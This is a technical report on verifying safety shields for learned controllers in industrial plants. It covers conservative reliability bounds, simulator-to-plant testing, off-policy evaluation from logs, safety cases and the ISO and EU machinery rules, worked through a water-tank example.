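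Expert judgement has a similar limit. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) starts from the view that experts can rarely be certain of a safety claim. Suppose an expert is 99 per cent sure that a shield's failure rate is below 10⁻⁶ per hour. If the expert is wrong and nothing else is known about the failure rate, the shield might fail immediately. The probability of a failure in the first hour could therefore be as high as about 1 per cent, nearly all of it due to the expert's doubt rather than the claimed rate.

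If a shield's proof, program and state information are correct, the shield can fail only after the plant has departed from the model. The rate of departures is therefore an upper limit on the rate of violations. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same approach for fault-tolerant systems, where engineers conservatively treat any false assumption as a system failure.

Counting departures does not reduce the hours needed to support a given limit, but it can expose problems before a violation occurs. Engineers can also split the claim into two parts that are easier to test. First, showing that the rate is below 10⁻⁴ departures per hour takes 30,000 hours without a departure, or 3.4 years on one unit. Second, if engineers provoke 300 departures under typical conditions and none causes a violation, they can put an upper limit of about 1 per cent on the share of departures that cause violations.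 Together, these results give an upper limit of 10⁻⁶ violations per hour, with at least 90 per cent confidence. The provoked departures have to resemble natural ones, which is difficult to establish when nobody has yet seen a natural departure.

Littlewood and Strigini add that the proof itself can contain errors. They expect better techniques to reduce these errors, but not to remove the possibility that the model doesn't match reality.

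**Rare-event simulation.** Engineers can make dangerous events more frequent in a simulator and then correct the estimate for the change. Opening the worn valve at 95 litres leads to an overflow only if demand fails in all three steps, and the probability of that is 0.05³, or 0.0125 per cent. An ordinary simulation would produce about one overflow in 8,000 openings. If engineers raise the probability of failed demand to 0.5, one opening in eight leads to an overflow. They count each of these as (0.05/0.5)³ = 0.001 of an overflow, which brings the average back to 0.0125 per cent. A thousand runs then give an estimate with a standard error of about 8 per cent of its value. An ordinary simulation would need more than a million runs to be as precise.

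This method, called importance sampling, greatly reduces the computation needed to estimate the probability of rare events. It cannot correct for a wrong model, so if demand actually fails in 20 per cent of steps, the estimate is 64 times too low, however many runs are used.

The most practical response is to require less of the shield and add an independent layer of protection. Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing the surrounding system so that it does not need extremely reliable software. They cite a British guideline for nuclear power, under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so separate protection has to provide any further reliability.

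For the tank, that protection could be a float switch on a separate inlet valve, which has to act only when the shield fails. For a safety function that a plant seldom needs, Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* gives the accident rate as the rate of demands on the function multiplied by the probability that it fails on demand. For a target of 10⁻⁶ accidents per hour, the shield's share is as follows.

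| Probability that the switch fails on demand | Failure rate permitted for the shield, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time on one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No switch | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 342 years |
| 0.1 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 0.01 | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 3.4 years |

Testing the switch is far easier than testing the shield. According to Ladkin and Littlewood, 300 demands without a failure are enough to show a failure probability below 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence, and a technician can create a demand by lifting the float. Even with a better switch, the shield could not be much less reliable under this calculation. At 10⁻⁴ failures per hour, the shield's failures already place a demand on the switch almost once a year. Above once a year, the hourly bands would apply to the switch as well.

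The multiplication is also valid only if the shield and the switch fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini warn that components often fail together because they share an environment. If 5 per cent of the shield's failures had a cause that also disabled the switch, such as a power cut or debris in the water, the accident rate in the last row would be about 6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, six times the target. The switch therefore needs its own sensor, valve and power supply, and engineers have to look for events that could disable both the shield and the switch.

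## How to test whether simulator results hold on a real plant

Engineers can gain operating experience with a shield only by running it on the plant, where its mistakes can cause damage, so they need tests that can expose a wrong model earlier. The tests below are ordered roughly from the cheapest and safest to the most expensive and risky. No single test supports all four premises behind applying simulator results to the plant: the record contains no violations, the simulator matches the plant, engineers can compute and run the shield, and there are enough varied runs to bound the violation rate.

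| Test | Premise it supports | What to measure | Result that should stop deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, delay and faults in the simulator | Record without violations; varied runs | Smallest disturbance that causes a violation | The plant's sensors or valves can have errors of that size |
| Independent test simulator | Match with the plant, in part | Violations; transitions that the shield model excludes | A violation, or an excluded transition that the plant could make |
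| Larger industrial benchmark | Computation | Slowest decision; memory; states without an allowed action | Missed deadlines, or too few allowed actions to do the task |
| Replay of plant logs | Match with the plant | Share of recorded transitions outside the predicted set | An unexplained transition of this kind near the safety boundary |
| Real controller, simulated plant | Running the shield | Late or lost commands; behaviour after a restart | A fault that leaves the plant without a safe command |
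| On the plant without authority to act | Match with the plant; running the shield | As for logs, but with live sensors | Unexplained transitions, missing readings or late decisions |
| Limited live control | Match with the plant; bound on the violation rate | Violations; use of the fallback and of conventional protection | A violation, or an unplanned activation of the conventional protection |

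If a test fails, engineers have to correct the shield and repeat every test that the correction could affect.

### From the simulator to live control

To find out how much error a shield tolerates, experimenters add noise, delays and faults to the simulator, increasing one disturbance at a time until the first violation occurs. Suppose the shield for the basic tank with irregular demand forbids opening the valve when the gauge reads above 94 litres. The shield tolerates a gauge delay of two steps, but with a delay of three the level could reach 102 litres, which is above the safe limit. If the plant's maintenance records include three-step delays, the shield is not ready for that plant.

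Experimenters should also combine disturbances. The same shield withstands a gauge that reads 1 litre too low, but adding a two-step delay to that error can bring the level to 101 litres.

A test simulator is independent only if its developers have not seen the shield model and work from other data. A second simulator can expose failures in a controller designed from a simpler model, as Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) show in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*. They used their earlier method to design a controller for a small wheeled robot from simple equations and a bound on the difference between those equations and a detailed physics simulator. The bound treated the simulator as deterministic, but the simulator includes random effects. When they ran the controller there 1,000 times from one starting point, the robot hit an obstacle in 44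 runs.

With a new bound that allowed for randomness, none of the 1,000 runs ended in a collision. But the guarantee covers only the average path, which can clear an obstacle that individual runs hit. Sangeerth and colleagues also compared their equations with a simulator, not a physical robot. Two simulators can share an error, for instance if both teams take the valve's flow from the same incorrect data sheet.

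Larger benchmarks test whether engineers can compute the shield at all. An early example is the Industrial Benchmark, which Hein, Depeweg and colleagues published in 2017. It combines difficulties common in industry, such as continuous controls, delayed effects, noise and hidden variables, without copying any particular plant. It scores agents on consumption and wear and has no forbidden states, so anyone who tests a shield on it has to add some. The microgrid, with its thousands of state variables, is a more recent example.

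Engineers can connect the real controller to a simulated plant to test the equipment that will run the shield. In industry this is often a programmable logic controller, a rugged computer that operates valves and pumps. Lademann and colleagues note that manufacturers often do not disclose the logic of local controllers, but a test with the real device includes that logic even if nobody has modelled it. Engineers can disconnect the network, restart the shield or send it old readings, and check that the controller still issues a safe command. Since no fixed valve position keeps the tank safe for long, its controller needs a simple rule based on the tank's level that works without the shield.

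Next, the shield and the agent can run on the plant without controlling it. They receive live readings and record their decisions while the existing controller operates the plant. This tests the sensors, the timing and the code that turns readings into states, but not the effects of the agent's actions. If the agent proposes opening the valve at 99 litres and the existing controller closes it, the trial doesn't show what would have happened if the valve had opened. In the Darmstadt heating network, the simulator predicted the temperature deviation correctly under the old controller but poorly under the agent. A trial in which the agent had no control would probably not have revealed this error.

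Limited live control can reveal such problems. Engineers restrict the agent's range and hours, and test the conventional protection before they start. But if the agent must keep the level between 20 and 80 litres, the trial won't test the shield's rule at 100 litres. Engineers can instead move the shield's upper limit to 80 litres for the trial. The shield then has to intervene at 80 litres, and if it makes a mistake, the level is still 20 litres below the original limit. This tests the shield's decisions but not the plant's behaviour between 80 and 100 litres.

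### Testing a new policy on old logs

Plant logs can also provide evidence about a policy that has never run on the plant. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, use records of the controller already in place. For each recorded action a in state s, their method compares the probabilities with which the two policies choose it:

ρ = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s).

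The method multiplies these ratios along a recorded run and uses the product to weight the costs. Suppose the old controller opened the valve at 98 litres in 10 per cent of cases, and the new policy would do so in 50 per cent. A cost that follows one such opening then counts five times. The weighted average estimates the new policy's cost on the real plant. The policy passes the test only if an upper confidence limit on that cost is below the permitted value.

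Engineers can check the limit after every batch of runs and stop as soon as the policy passes. The method also divides the permitted error probability among successive tests, so that the total covers any number of updates. If the simulator is poor, the test needs more data, but the guarantee still holds.

Tangri and Calliess tested the method on three simulated tasks, training it in a second, deliberately optimistic simulator. Over 20 training runs per task, the method stayed within its permitted error probability of 10 per cent and earned more reward than the two other methods that stayed safe. A method that learned directly in the target environment earned the most reward but often exceeded the safety limit.

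The guarantee assumes that runs are independent and start from a fixed distribution, and that the plant does not change. Tangri and Calliess acknowledge that many production systems run without resets and change over time. The old controller must also have tried every action that the new policy might take. This is a serious obstacle in industry because a rule-based controller always takes the same action in the same state, so its logs cannot be used to test a policy that sometimes acts differently.

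The method also limits the average cost rather than the probability of a violation. Low limits still require a lot of data. Suppose a violation has a cost of 1 and the permitted average is 0.0001 per run. At 95 per cent confidence, the paper's formula requires averaging over at least 60,000 runs, even for a policy that never causes a violation. At one run per day, that would take 164 years.

### Checking the shield model near the boundary

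The basic test of a worst-case shield is to check that each recorded transition leads to one of the next states listed by the shield's model. Any other transition is a departure from the model. Engineers should count departures separately for different distances from the safety boundary, because an error that is harmless in a half-full tank can make a full one overflow.

Suppose the basic tank shares a water main with several others. When it is nearly full, the others usually are too and have closed their valves, so the pressure in the main is higher. At 98 litres and above, an open valve lets in 3 litres per step instead of 2, and the level rises by 2 litres instead of the 1 the model predicts. The old controller rarely opened the valve at high levels, so its log contains few examples of this.

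| Level when the valve opened | Recorded openings | Average error | Departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–89 litres | 9,900 | 0 | 0 |
| 90–97 litres | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| 98 litres | 10 | 1 litre | 10 |
| 99 litres | 0 | Unknown | Unknown |
| All levels | 10,000 | 0.001 litre | 10 |

The model was wrong every time at 98 litres, although its average error was only 0.001 litre and 99.9 per cent of the transitions lay within the predicted set. These errors caused no overflow because the level rose only to 100 litres. But the shield also allows the valve to open at 99 litres, where the same error would cause an overflow. If the old controller had never opened the valve above 97 litres, the log would contain no errors.

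More data from normal operation would help only slowly. By the zero-failure bound, engineers need about 300 openings at 98 litres without a departure to show that fewer than 1 per cent of such openings depart from the model. At the rate in the table, they would have to record 300,000 openings to get that many. They can collect the data faster by deliberately filling the tank during commissioning, with the drain open and staff present. Where such an experiment is too dangerous, the model should use a physical limit, such as the most the pipe can deliver. The model can allow a wide range of outcomes near the boundary and a narrower range elsewhere.

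Sangeerth and colleagues computed an error bound of this kind that varies with the state and action. They set their simulator to many closely spaced states, ran each available action 1,000 times and fitted a function that bounds the measured differences. They extended the bound to the states in between by assuming that behaviour changes only gradually between nearby states. Collecting the data took about 8.7 hours for a robot with three state variables.

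This approach suits a simulator, which experimenters can put in any state. Engineers can rarely put a real plant in states near the boundary, where its behaviour may change abruptly. In the tank example, the error jumps from 0 to 1 litre as the level rises from 97 to 98 litres, so engineers who measured only at lower levels would miss it.

A shield that predicts several steps ahead needs the same check over its whole horizon. An error of 0.1 litres per step may be too small to distinguish from the gauge's noise, but it can add up to 0.9 litres after nine steps.

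For a probabilistic shield, engineers also have to compare how often events occur in the plant's log with the probabilities the shield assumes. If the shield assumes that demand fails with a probability of 0.05 at each step, a log of 10,000 steps should contain about 500 failures, and usually between 457 and 543. Engineers should also check whether failures cluster. If failures are independent, three in a row should begin only about once in 10,000 steps. A log with 20 such sequences would mean that the worn valve is much more likely to cause an overflow than the shield calculates, even if the total is exactly 500.

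### How well a simulator predicts real outcomes

A paired trial runs the same task in the simulator and on the real system, with the same starting state, commands and recorded disturbances. Differences between the two results show the simulator's error. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey, points out that repeating the simulation does not remove such errors.

Researchers have recently combined a few paired trials with many simulated ones. The basic estimate is

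real average ≈ average simulated outcome + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs.

If an agent completes 90 per cent of simulated tasks, and in the pairs its real success rate is 5 percentage points lower, the estimate is 85 per cent. The simulator supplies the numbers and the pairs correct its bias. How much this helps depends on the correlation ρ between real and simulated outcomes. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, show that with n pairs and k additional simulations, the best weighting reduces the variance of the estimate to

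1 − ρ² · k / (k + n)

times the variance from the n real trials alone. Even with unlimited simulation, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance by only 25 per cent. A reduction of 90 per cent takes a correlation of about 0.95.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) uses a related method called prediction-powered inference. Its tests used a robot arm that picked up toy kitchen items.

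| Work | Task | Pairs | Additional simulations | Correlation | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Car at junctions, distance to the nearest vehicle | 138 | 781 | 0.995 | As precise as 807 real runs |
| Luo and colleagues | Four-legged robot, speed control | 200 | 400 | 0.07 | Almost none |
| Badithela and colleagues | Robot arm trained on one object | 60 | Up to 700 | 0.72 | Over 25% fewer real trials |
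| Badithela and colleagues | Robot arm with a general-purpose model | 60 | Over 2,100 | 0.59 | Over 20% fewer real trials |

The correlation varied widely even on the same robot arm. When Badithela and colleagues left out the hardest of four starting positions for the general-purpose model, it fell to about −0.05 and simulation brought no benefit. Engineers therefore have to measure the correlation for the policy and conditions they want to test, rather than take it from another project.

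For the four-legged robot, Luo and colleagues trained a small network to predict real results from simulated ones. This raised the correlation to 0.62, and they report that matching the improved precision without simulation would have taken 38 per cent more real tests. That figure appears to leave out the pairs of simulated and real results used to train the network. The variance fell by only about 6 per cent.

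Both methods assume that the pairs and the additional simulations are independent draws from the same range of conditions. The robot arm study only approximately met this assumption, because the paired trials used about 120 real objects while the additional simulations used objects from a digital library. Badithela and colleagues also found that *Sim2Val*'s confidence intervals can be too narrow, because it estimates the variance from the sample. Their own intervals are valid for any number of trials if the assumptions hold. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same approach to delicate handling tasks, with separate confidence limits for the simulated average and for the correction.

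All these numbers concern average performance. For violations, the useful relation is

P(real violation) ≤ P(simulated violation) + P(real violation without a simulated one).

More simulations reduce the uncertainty only in the first term. Even if none of 60 pairs contains a real violation that the simulator missed, the upper limit on the second term is about 5 per cent. Luo and colleagues say that their method covers the mean and that they leave rare, extreme outcomes to other tests.

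Engineers learn more from each pair if they compare how close the two systems came to the boundary. Suppose that in 60 pairs, the real tank never came more than 3 litres closer to overflowing than the simulated one. For another pair under the same conditions, the probability of a larger difference is at most 1 in 61. Engineers can use 3 litres as a first estimate of the margin, but a bound of 1 in 61 is far too high to support a safety claim for a plant.

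### What a study should report

A reader can judge how far a result might transfer if a study includes the following:

- **Violations with confidence limits.** "No violations in 1,000 independent episodes, upper limit 0.3 per cent per episode" tells a reader more than "safe". Training and later operation need separate figures.
- **Intervention rate.** The figure should cover the whole run and, separately, the states near the boundary.
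- **Task performance.** The comparison should include the agent without the shield and the backup policy alone.
- **Computation time.** The slowest decision matters more than the average, and it needs the deadline and the hardware beside it.
- **Infeasible states.** These are states in which the shield had no allowed action, as happened in the driving tests in CARLA. The study should give their number and what the shield did in each.
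- **Behaviour outside the model.** This includes the smallest disturbance that caused a violation, the time until a monitor detected it, and what the system did in the meantime.

The study should also state where the shield model came from, whether any of the data used to build it was also used in the test, and what any confidence figure refers to. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* distinguishes confidence in an estimate of physical performance from the probability that a simulated and a physical test give the same pass/fail result. A simulator can accurately predict which runs will pass and still be wrong about how close they come to the boundary.

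### Joining proof, tests and monitoring

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. For a shield, the argument has to show why a proof about a model supports a safety claim about a real plant. The table outlines a safety case for the tank.

| Claim | Evidence before operation | Check during operation |
|---|---|---|
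| The shield's rules follow from its model | Proof, and a second program that checks the rules | Confirmation that the approved version is running |
| The software applies the rules in time | Fault tests, and tests on the real controller | Alarm for late decisions |
| The shield receives the correct level | Calibration and delay tests of the gauge | Comparison with a second gauge |
| The plant stays within the model | Logs, experiments near the boundary and paired trials | Comparison of every transition with the predicted set |
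| Separate protection prevents an overflow if another claim is false | Tests of the float switch and its valve | Regular repeat tests, and a record of each activation |

Plant tests and monitoring check whether the plant stays within the model, which the proof does not establish. A monitor detects a departure only after it has happened, so the separate protection has to cover the time between the departure and its detection.

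Monitoring should also include a rule for when to withdraw the case. Suppose the case assumes an average of at most one departure per 10,000 hours. At that maximum rate, the expected number in a year of continuous operation is about 0.9, and the probability of four or more is about 1.2 per cent. A fourth departure within a year is therefore good evidence that the assumption is false, and the operator should return to conventional control even if no violation has occurred. A single departure may justify the same response if it is close to the boundary.

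A monitor normally ignores small differences because sensors are noisy. The shield of Odriozola-Olalde and colleagues, for example, updates its model only when the prediction error exceeds a threshold. In a safety case, that threshold has to be smaller than the shield's margin for error. Otherwise the monitor ignores errors large enough to cause a violation.

The case must also list the changes that would invalidate it. Lademann and colleagues write that industrial energy systems change continuously, for example by gradually losing efficiency or gaining new components, and they expect such changes to require retraining and recalibrating the simulator. Each change should trigger the tests whose results it could alter.

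### Technical standards for learned safety functions

In a 2023 review of research on shields, Odriozola-Olalde and colleagues found only one method that took functional safety standards into account, Thumm and Althoff's shield for the robot arm.

The main international document on the subject is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024). It covers three situations: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard equipment controlled by AI, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. A shield computed from a handwritten model belongs to the second, even if it guards a neural network. A learned safety filter belongs to the first, so the neural network itself has to be dependable.

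TR 5469 is a technical report, so it describes risks and methods but does not set requirements. ISO/IEC published it on 8 January 2024, and it was still current in August 2026. Its successor, TS 22440, will have three parts:

- Part 1 will set requirements for the same three situations. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards institute, engineers are to use it together with existing functional safety standards. DIN still listed its own edition as a project in May 2026.
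- Part 2 will give guidance, according to the proposal ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*.
- Part 3 will contain examples. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* dates its registration as a project to May 2024.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 sets safety requirements for machinery sold in the European Union. It applies from 20 January 2027, corrected from 14 January, according to the machine safety consultancy IBF Solutions. IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes* notes that the definition of machinery includes software that acts as a safety component. A shield could therefore fall under the regulation even if a supplier sells it separately.

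The regulation's strictest rules apply to safety components that have fully or partially self-evolving behaviour and use machine learning to ensure safety functions, and to machinery with such systems built in. Part A of Annex I lists both, and manufacturers must have them assessed by an independent body. A shield that relearns its model during operation would probably fall into this category, but a shield with fixed rules and no machine learning probably would not. The wording is unclear about whether a neural network that stops learning before delivery counts as self-evolving.

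The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, amends both this regulation and the EU's AI Act. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that the amendment moves machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. The Act's technical obligations for high-risk AI then no longer apply directly to machinery, and a manufacturer should not need a separate conformity assessment under the Act.

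Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticises this change because AI increasingly does what mechanical safeguards or human judgement once did, and its failure can injure or kill workers. A commentary, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, argues in effect that the protection has moved rather than disappeared. The European Commission must adopt further legal acts that add the AI Act's high-risk requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. How much protection workers keep will depend on the wording and timing of those acts.

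The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), writing in May before the final text, expected that manufacturers could rely on standards developed for the AI Act until machinery-specific standards exist. Until harmonised standards are available, it advises them to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and to take account of the state of science and technology.
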